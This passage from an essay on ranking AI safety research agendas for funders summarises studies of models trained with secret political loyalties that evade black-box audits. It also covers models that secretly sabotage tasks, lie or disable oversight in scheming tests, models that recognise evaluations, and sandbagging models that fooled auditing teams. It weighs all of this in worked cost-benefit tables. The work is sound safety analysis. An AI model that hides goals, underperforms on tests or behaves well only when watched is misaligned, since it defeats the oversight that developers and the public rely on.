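In a related case from Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, the hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. None of the interpretability tools helped the investigator find it. A tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation did help, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the investigator identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The result suggests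 that looking inside a model will not always be the best way to find favouritism, although flattering a group is different from secretly working for it.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes models of three sizes that were trained to encourage extreme acts benefiting one politician, but only in certain conversations. In held-out conversations of that kind, the models did so about 70 per cent of the time. When a different politician stood to benefit, they did so at most once in 100 conversations.

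Auditors who could only prompt the models and read their answers found nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about. Telling them which kind of conversation triggered the behaviour did not help. Even with the politician's name, none of the five standard methods succeeded in more than 17 per cent of attempts on any of the three models.

Auditors could try every suspect in turn, but the work grows quickly. The earlier estimate for an AI company was about 25 high-priority suspects. If auditors also considered 100 possible triggers and ran 20 audits for each combination, they would need

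25 × 100 × 20 = 50,000

audits. For 2,000 suspects, they would need four million. They would also have to compare each suspect with other people, since even a model without the loyalty can look guilty. When auditors knew both the politician and the trigger, the smallest model seemed loyal in 70 per cent of audits before the researchers had trained it to be.

Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read random samples of the data and rated how worrying each one was. Even when the researchers had mixed the harmful examples with much more ordinary text, one of the three samples it rated most worrying was harmful, which would be enough to start an investigation. But a more sophisticated attacker might disguise the examples, and a company's leader might not let auditors see the data.

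The researchers did not try interpretability tools on these models. They thought such tools might succeed where conversation had failed, because earlier work had used simple probes of internal activity to detect models with planted backdoors. Testing this would be a good use of a small grant for a funder worried about power concentration, since the models already exist.

She should be careful about applying the result to a coup. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* distinguishes loyalties by how often they are active and how much freedom the model has to choose what to do. The politician's models had a narrow loyalty. Someone planning a coup might need a model that looks for opportunities in many situations and uses its own judgement. Its behaviour would give auditors more chances to notice the loyalty, but a model capable enough for that might also be better at recognising an audit.

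It is therefore uncertain how much audits would help prevent coups, but they would probably help more than the other four agendas when a leader plotting a coup needs the model's loyalty to stay secret. They would help much less when a leader openly orders an obedient model to help. They would also do little about ordinary criminals, who seldom get the chance to plant anything in a model, or about gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any model having a hidden goal.

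### Covert behaviour and tests that models recognise

Auditors search a model for a hidden aim without knowing what it is, whereas researchers who study scheming build tests that give a model a chance to deceive. Some also train models to act covertly less often, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did in 2025. Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, list cases from tests for scheming in which models secretly tried to use a forbidden tool, sabotaged a task, lied about their actions or tried to disable their oversight.

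The obvious measure of success is how far the rate of covert behaviour falls after training. But a model may behave well because it has recognised the test. Suppose that a model acts covertly in 10 per cent of tests before training and 1 per cent afterwards, which looks like a reduction of 90 per cent. Suppose also that it never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and that training raises the share of tests it recognises from 20 to 80 per cent. Its rate of covert behaviour in the tests it does not recognise is then

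Before training: 0.10 / 0.8 = 12.5%

After training: 0.01 / 0.2 = 5%

Training has still reduced covert actions, but by 60 per cent rather than 90, and the model is five times as likely to act covertly in real use as the test results suggest.

Correcting for this requires knowing how often a model recognises tests, which is hard to measure. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) calls this recognition a standing problem for evaluations of scheming. It studies models that behave differently depending on oversight, and reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can amplify this difference. The researchers checked the models' written reasoning for suspicion of a test and also asked the models directly.

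An outside benchmark's judge found signs that the model suspected it was being tested in 6 to 23 per cent of runs with the original model and a comparison model, but in no more than 1 per cent of runs with the model the researchers had built to study scheming. That model's written reasoning alone cannot show whether it rarely suspected a test or suspected one without writing this down.

Researchers can also make tests harder to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an auditing agent instructions, tools and code from real deployments. On their measure of how closely audits resemble real use, the average score rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. This mildly reassuring result suggests that the models had not been behaving better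 just because the audits looked artificial. But the audits tested for reward hacking, and a scheming model has more reason to behave differently when it is being watched.

Even if researchers solved all these problems, scheming research would cover the narrowest range of risks of the five agendas. A criminal can use a model that helps him openly, and people can lose influence when firms hand over their decisions to AI systems that conceal nothing. The agenda also doesn't cover all of misalignment, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed little sign of scheming against people. Work on detecting deception may help expose a secret loyalty, but audits already get much of the credit for that, and a funder should not count it twice.

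### Hidden abilities and tests for dangerous ones

There is still good reason to give scheming research some credit for reducing misuse. Companies decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing what it can do. Shah and colleagues describe how a developer can argue that a model needs no special safeguards against misuse because it lacks the abilities that would make misuse plausible. They use a similar argument for misalignment, that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Both arguments fail if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on the tests.

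Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether people could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, some of which performed worse under test conditions than they were able to. The others were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make them look suspicious. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models.

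After up to 160 hours of combined work, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had missed a sandbagging model and flagged all three harmless ones. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would average.

The team's failure is worrying, but it provides little evidence of how often real models sandbag. The researchers trained the hidden behaviour into the models directly, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbagged as a result of its own reasoning might leave clearer evidence. With only two teams and a handful of models, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often such audits would fail.

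One method, training the sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a question from the test, did restore their full performance. But this training also improved some harmless models, so the team could not use it to reliably identify which models were sandbagging.

A company that only wants to know what its model can do does not need to determine why the model underperformed. If training raises the model's score on a test of biological knowledge, the company should use the higher score, whether or not the earlier low score was deliberate. Mistaking a harmless model for a scheming one is a problem for scheming research but matters much less for deciding on misuse safeguards.

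A model may hide an ability without scheming. Taylor and colleagues note that shallow unlearning could cause this by accident, leaving an ability in place that the model no longer shows. Training a model not to refuse could have a similar effect if it learns to give poor answers where it used to decline. A malicious developer could also make a model hide an ability on purpose. Testing for hidden abilities is therefore useful even to someone who thinks models are unlikely to scheme.

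How much misuse such testing would prevent depends on what companies do when a test finds nothing. Suppose that a dangerous model causes expected harm of 1 with safeguards and 5 without them. If there is a 3 per cent chance that the model hides its abilities and its developer leaves out the safeguards as a result, the expected harm is

0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 5 = 1.12

Perfect tests would bring this down to 1, a reduction of about 11 per cent. If the developer would add the safeguards as a precaution anyway, better tests would prevent nothing. Several leading developers are already close to doing this for biology, because their tests no longer rule out a high risk.

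The 3 per cent should also include only cases in which a criminal could use the hidden ability. A model that performed badly for everyone would be as useless to him as to the testers. The danger is greater if the model performs better for customers than for testers, or if the criminal has its weights and can retrain it himself. Hidden abilities therefore matter most when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

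Developers will not always be able to train a model on correct answers. Taylor and colleagues found that this training did not work when the examples came from different tasks, on which the models had not been hiding anything. An expert can write examples for a known virology technique, but no expert knows the correct answer for a weapon that nobody has yet designed, so a developer would need another way to tell whether a model was holding back. A funder should give scheming research as a whole a small positive score for misuse, and a higher score to projects that could reveal abilities beyond those of human experts.

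## How the ranking changes as the risk estimates change

At least one existing ranking of research counts misuse. Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien and colleagues ran a survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They asked about severe harm from any cause, so a terrorist attack planned with a chatbot counts as much as an attack by a misaligned system. Of the survey's 105 areas of work, 76 got enough ratings to rank.

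The table shows the areas closest to the five agendas, together with some related tests of what models can do. As before, promise is importance multiplied by tractability.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
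| 4 | Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden abilities, including sandbagging | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 7–8 |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 |
| 38 | Auditing and filtering training data | 4.00 | 3.50 | 14.00 | 4 |
| 51 | Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 4 |
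| 62 | Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 3.60 | 2.80 | 10.08 | 5 |
| 67 | Targeted changes to model behaviour, including unlearning | 3.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 4–5 |

Counting misuse was not enough to push the defences against it up the ranking. Jailbreak defence ranked 51st, and unlearning belongs to the area ranked 67th. The 62nd area covers ways to stop a model from learning dangerous tasks during pretraining, which is closer to removable modules than to unlearning, and some data filtering fits the 38th. The experts' view of removing dangerous knowledge is therefore spread over three scores, none of them high.

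Interpretability audits are hard to place too. The area ranked 13th covers checking whether interpretability methods are reliable, including when researchers use them to change a model. Feature and circuit analysis, which looks for individual concepts and mechanisms inside a model, ranked only 60th, and experts disagreed about it more than about any other area but one. A separate area for auditing mechanisms got too few ratings to rank. The 13th place therefore shows support for testing interpretability tools, but not necessarily for using them to search for hidden goals.

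Between three and eight people rated most of these areas, so small differences in rank mean little. The weapons evaluations would have dropped from second to fifth if one of their three raters had marked their importance a point lower. The gap between control and jailbreak defence depends less on any one rater. For jailbreak defence to match control's ratings, all four of its raters would have had to rate its tractability a point higher, and one would have had to raise the importance rating as well. The same four people probably rated both areas, because both belong to the survey's robustness category and respondents saw every area in a category they chose.

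### Why tests for misuse outranked defences against it

The experts rated some misuse work highly. Evaluations of hacking ability came fifth and work on quantifying cyber threats ninth, so three of the top nine areas mainly concern what people could do with a dangerous model. These areas scored differently from the defences on both importance and tractability. Jailbreak defence came 51st. It would have come 19th if it had kept its own importance rating but had the tractability rating of the weapons evaluations, and 28th if it had kept its own tractability rating but had their importance rating.

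The low tractability rating makes sense because a decade of papers on adversarial robustness had produced few defences that worked, whereas ten million dollars over two years can pay for a good new test of whether a model helps people grow viruses. O'Brien and colleagues found the same preference throughout the survey. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms rather than addressing their causes.

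The difference in importance is more questionable. Developers can use a good test to decide which safeguards a model needs, and governments can use it to decide which models to restrict, so a rater could reasonably give the test credit for everything that follows. But a test doesn't prevent misuse by itself. If it shows that a model could help a terrorist, the developer still has to withhold the model or protect it, and protecting it may require the jailbreak defences that ranked 51st. The two kinds of work are partly complements, so a funder who treats them as independent could fund excellent tests without the defences needed to act on the results.

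The two kinds of work also had different raters. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who had published in each area, so three evaluation specialists may have been more optimistic about their field than four robustness specialists were about theirs. Since the answers were anonymous, nobody can check whether experts favoured their own work.

The experts may also have been too pessimistic about defences. They answered before AISI reported that biological safeguards had become much harder to break, and before the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on data filtering. The five tractability ratings for limiting harmful abilities varied so much that at least one expert must have agreed that $10 million would bring significant progress. Experts surveyed today might well rank both areas higher.

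Multi-agent research did much better. All six of its areas came in the top 18, with metrics and evaluations seventh and security eighth. This partly fits the earlier argument that structural risk favours such work. However, multi-agent security is largely about malicious agents, which is closer to misuse than to structural risk. The area closest to structural risk, on how networks of agents could destabilise systems such as financial markets and energy grids, came 18th. The three areas of cooperative AI, which could help competitors make and keep agreements, came 56th, 57th and 64th.

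The list also included methods for preventing the concentration of power, but no more than two people rated their importance or tractability, so O'Brien and colleagues left them out of the ranking. Most respondents were machine-learning researchers or computer scientists, and few felt able to judge the subject, so the omission shouldn't be read as a low score. The survey also deliberately omitted governance, which includes many of the remedies for structural risk. It therefore gives a funder almost no help in deciding how much weight to put on coups or gradual disempowerment.

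### A worked example with three agendas

Each expert gave one importance rating per area, covering all severe harm together, so a funder cannot adjust the results to her own estimate of the risk from misuse. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked how large each risk was, but not which measures would reduce it. Anyone who wants to fill in the whole formula therefore has to estimate some of the effects herself.

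The effects below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that a fixed sum could pay for any one of three programmes, and that each would remove the following percentages of the two risks:

| Programme | Effect on misalignment | Effect on misuse |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scheming research | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Monitoring | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Jailbreak robustness | 0.5 | 4.0 |

Monitoring here means systems that watch AI agents and flag harmful actions, whether the harm comes from a user's intent or the AI's misalignment. Of all the parts of AI control, it has the strongest case for helping against both misuse and misalignment. Scheming research gets a little credit for reducing misuse because it can reveal dangerous abilities that a model hides from testers. Robustness research also gets a little credit for reducing misalignment risk, since it protects the models that check other models.

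Let r be the misuse-to-misalignment ratio. If we measure value in units of one per cent of misalignment risk, the formula becomes

Value = effect on misalignment + r × effect on misuse

Scheming research and monitoring are equally valuable when

3.0 + 0.2r = 2.0 + 2.0r

which gives r = 1 / 1.8, or about 0.56. Monitoring and robustness are equally valuable when

2.0 + 2.0r = 0.5 + 4.0r

which gives r = 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. Scheming research therefore leads below 0.56, monitoring leads between 0.56 and 0.75, and robustness leads above 0.75. (Robustness overtakes scheming research at about 0.66, which settles second and third place while monitoring leads.)

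The last column uses the ratio from the Delphi study's business-as-usual estimates:

| Programme | r = 0.1 | r = 0.65 | r = 1.24 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scheming research | **3.02** | 3.13 | 3.25 |
| Monitoring | 2.20 | **3.30** | 4.48 |
| Jailbreak robustness | 0.90 | 3.10 | **5.46** |

Scheming research is worth almost the same in every column because it does little to reduce misuse. Robustness research is worth six times as much in the last column as in the first.

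The estimates discussed earlier fall on either side of the middle range. The survey that divided existential risk gave a ratio of about 0.3 and the forecasting tournament gave about 0.4, so scheming research leads on both. Robustness leads on the Delphi ratio. The adjustments for the July incidents, to roughly 0.2 and 0.85, don't change either leader. Given these effects, two funders could agree on every fact about AI and still choose differently. One who cares only about existential catastrophe should fund scheming research, while one who wants to prevent a million deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2030 should fund robustness.

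The Delphi ratio also runs from 0.55 to 2.5, depending on whether dangerous capabilities count as misalignment or misuse. A ratio of 0.55 is just inside the range where scheming research leads, while 2.5 is far into the range where robustness leads. Saeri and colleagues also report that their experts disagreed more about misalignment than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. Much of the uncertainty in r therefore comes from its denominator, and more data on cyberattacks won't remove it.

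### A funder who does not know the ratio

Suppose a funder thinks that ratios of misuse risk to misalignment risk of 0.2 and 1.2 are equally likely. Scheming research is the best choice at 0.2, and robustness is the best at 1.2. If misalignment risk has a size of 1 in both cases, misuse risk has an average size of 0.7. At that ratio monitoring is worth 3.40, robustness 3.30 and scheming research 3.14, so monitoring is the best choice on average even though it isn't the best at either of the ratios she considers likely.

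However, she has to average the sizes of the risks, not their ratios. Suppose that misalignment has a size of 10 and misuse 2 on the first view, and that the sizes are 1 and 1.2 on the second. The ratios are still 0.2 and 1.2, but the average sizes are 5.5 and 1.6, which give a ratio of only 0.29, so scheming research leads. The first view has more influence because much more is at stake if it is true. People who fear misalignment most will therefore shift a shared budget towards it, even when they are neither more numerous nor more confident than anyone else.

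The loss from choosing the wrong programme depends on the ratio. At a ratio of 0.65, the best and worst programmes differ by only 6 per cent, so a funder gains little by deliberating over the order. At 0.1, a funder who wrongly chose robustness would get less than a third of the value of scheming research.

### A technique that helps wrongdoers

A training method that gives developers finer control over a model's goals might reduce misalignment but make misuse easier, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn. If such a method has an effect of 3.0 on misalignment and −1.0 on misuse, its value is 3.0 − r.

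If only misalignment counted, the method would tie with scheming research for first place. Monitoring overtakes it when the ratio of misuse risk to misalignment risk reaches 0.33, and robustness overtakes it at 0.5, so above 0.5 the method ranks last of the four. At the Delphi ratio it is worth 1.76, about a third as much as robustness. It would do more harm than good only if misuse risk were more than three times as large as misalignment risk.

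Most of this fall would happen even if the method did no harm. If its effect on misuse were zero instead of −1.0, monitoring would still overtake it at a ratio of 0.5 and robustness at 0.63. The negative effect therefore changes the order only for ratios between 0.33 and 0.63. With or without it, the method stays second below that range and comes last above it. The tradeoff that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe could matter a great deal in deciding whether to do the work at all, but it will less often decide how the work ranks.

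All of this assumes a funder too small to change r itself.

### Adding structural risk

Structural risk adds a third term to the value:

s × effect on structural risk

where s is the size of structural risk divided by the size of misalignment risk. Gradual disempowerment leaves the order much as it was, because the agendas differ so little in their effect on it.

Power concentration could change the order, because the agendas may differ more in their effect on it. The Delphi panel thought it about as likely as misalignment to cause a catastrophe, so s is about 1 if the two catastrophes would be equally bad. (Coups should then come out of the misuse estimate, or they will count twice.)

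The effect of monitoring AI agents could be positive or negative. O'Brien and colleagues report that respondents noted its similarity to surveillance and suggested that funders favour arrangements outside direct government control. A government that ran the monitors could learn what its opponents were doing with their AI systems, whereas an independent body might expose an official who was using AI agents to prepare a coup. Suppose the effect is −0.5 if the government runs the monitors and +0.5 if an independent body does.

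Now add interpretability audits, with an effect of 2.0 on misalignment, 0.2 on misuse and 1.2 on power concentration, because they might find a secret loyalty. Scheming research and robustness get zero for power concentration to keep the example simple. At a misuse ratio of 0.65, the values are:

| Programme | Power concentration not counted | s = 1, government runs the monitors | s = 1, independent body runs the monitors |
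|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scheming research | 3.13 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| Monitoring | **3.30** | 2.80 | **3.80** |
| Jailbreak robustness | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Interpretability audits | 2.13 | **3.33** | 3.33 |

If a government runs the monitors instead of an independent body, monitoring falls from first to last in the ranking and audits rise from last to first. The technology could be identical either way, so a funder may have to read a project's governance plan before ranking it.

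At the Delphi ratio of 1.24, however, robustness leads by enough to stay first in both cases. Structural risk is most likely to change which programme ranks first when the programmes are nearly tied on the other two risks combined, or when s is much larger than 1.

The effect of 1.2 overstates the benefit of audits, because power centralisation in the Delphi study also includes unfair access to the benefits of AI and growing inequality, which auditing a model's loyalties would not reduce. If coups that rely on secret loyalties made up only a fifth of the category, the effect would fall to 0.24, and audits would again rank last in both cases.

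But the estimate that s is about 1 may be too low. The study's scale put permanent authoritarian rule at the same level as a million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a figure closer to 100 million might be fairer. If power concentration were five times as harmful as the estimate implies, the reduction to a fifth would be cancelled. Audits could plausibly come first or last, and neither survey can narrow this down.

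### Changing the effects instead of the ratio

Assumptions about an agenda's effects can matter as much to its ranking as the danger of misuse, which people who disagree about rankings often argue about. At the Delphi ratio, robustness keeps its lead over monitoring until r falls from 1.24 to 0.75, a drop of 40 per cent. If r stays at 1.24, robustness loses its lead once its effect on misuse falls from 4.0 to about 3.2, a drop of only 20 per cent.

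A drop of that size is easy to imagine. If half of the attackers switch to a weaker company's model and get equally good help, the effect on misuse falls to 2.0. Monitoring then beats robustness by 1.5 at every ratio, however high the estimate of misuse risk, because the two do equally well against misuse and monitoring does more against misalignment.

The other programmes depend on similar assumptions. A monitor trained to catch sabotage by AI systems may be bad at recognising human criminals, in which case monitoring's effect on misuse might be 0.5 instead of 2.0. Scheming research might do less than it appears to if training mainly teaches models to recognise tests, which could cut its effect on misalignment from 3.0 to 1.5. The next table changes one effect at a time and leaves the others as they were in the first example:

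| Assumption changed | Leader at r = 0.1 | Leader at r = 0.65 | Leader at r = 1.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Scheming research | Monitoring | Robustness |
| Half of attackers switch models (robustness 2.0 on misuse) | Scheming research | Monitoring | Monitoring |
| Monitors miss most human criminals (monitoring 0.5 on misuse) | Scheming research | Scheming research | Robustness |
| Half the apparent gain is test recognition (scheming research 1.5 on misalignment) | Monitoring | Monitoring | Robustness |

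The range in which monitoring leads is especially sensitive to the estimate of monitoring's effect on misuse. It disappears if that effect is below about 1.7, slightly less than the 2.0 in the example. The case for monitoring as a compromise between the two risks therefore depends on one system, or at least one research programme, working well against both human criminals and hostile AI systems. Researchers should test whether this is possible before anyone relies on it.

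The value of unlearning depends even more on one technical question, whether the removed knowledge stays removed. Suppose that unlearning has an effect of 0.2 on misalignment, and an effect on misuse of 4.0 if the knowledge stays removed or 0.4 if attackers can usually restore it. At the Delphi ratio, unlearning is worth 5.16 if the knowledge stays removed, close behind robustness in the original example. If attackers can usually restore it, unlearning is worth 0.70, far less than any of the others. Researchers can measure durability by retraining a model, which is much easier than measuring the chance of a catastrophe. A funder who is undecided about unlearning would probably learn more from a good tampering test than from another survey of experts.

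The ratio and the effects also change together. Raising the threshold from a million deaths to human extinction lowers r and also changes which attackers matter. An amateur who needs a chatbot's help is unlikely to cause extinction, while a state that tried might steal the model's weights and train away its refusals. Jailbreak robustness would then remove a smaller share of the misuse risk, which is itself smaller at this threshold. Someone who replaces the Delphi ratio with an existential one but keeps the old effects will therefore still overrate jailbreak robustness. Changing the period can also change the effects, because defences that work against today's attackers may not work later against people with better AI systems of their own.

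### Direction of change for each agenda

The final table compares each agenda's rank with its rank when only misalignment counts. "Up" and "down" are relative to the other four agendas, so an agenda can go down even if counting another risk makes it slightly more valuable.

| Agenda | When misuse counts | When structural risk counts | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Up, especially if the agenda includes data filtering | Little change, though it could spread power or concentrate it | Attackers cannot cheaply restore the knowledge or get it from another model |
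| Jailbreak robustness | Up, for models on a company's own servers | Little change, or slightly up if refusals also bind the company's leaders | Attackers do not simply switch to a model that is easier to break |
| AI control | Up against scheming research, but down against jailbreak robustness | Up or down, depending on who runs the monitors and whether control speeds up a race | The same monitoring works on human criminals and on hostile AI systems |
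| Interpretability audits | Down, because few criminals can plant anything in a model | Up, if coups count | Auditors can find a well-hidden loyalty, and the company's leaders cannot stop them from looking |
| Scheming research | Down, because a model can help a criminal openly | Down against audits if coups count, otherwise little change | Training reduces deception itself, and does not mainly teach models to recognise tests |
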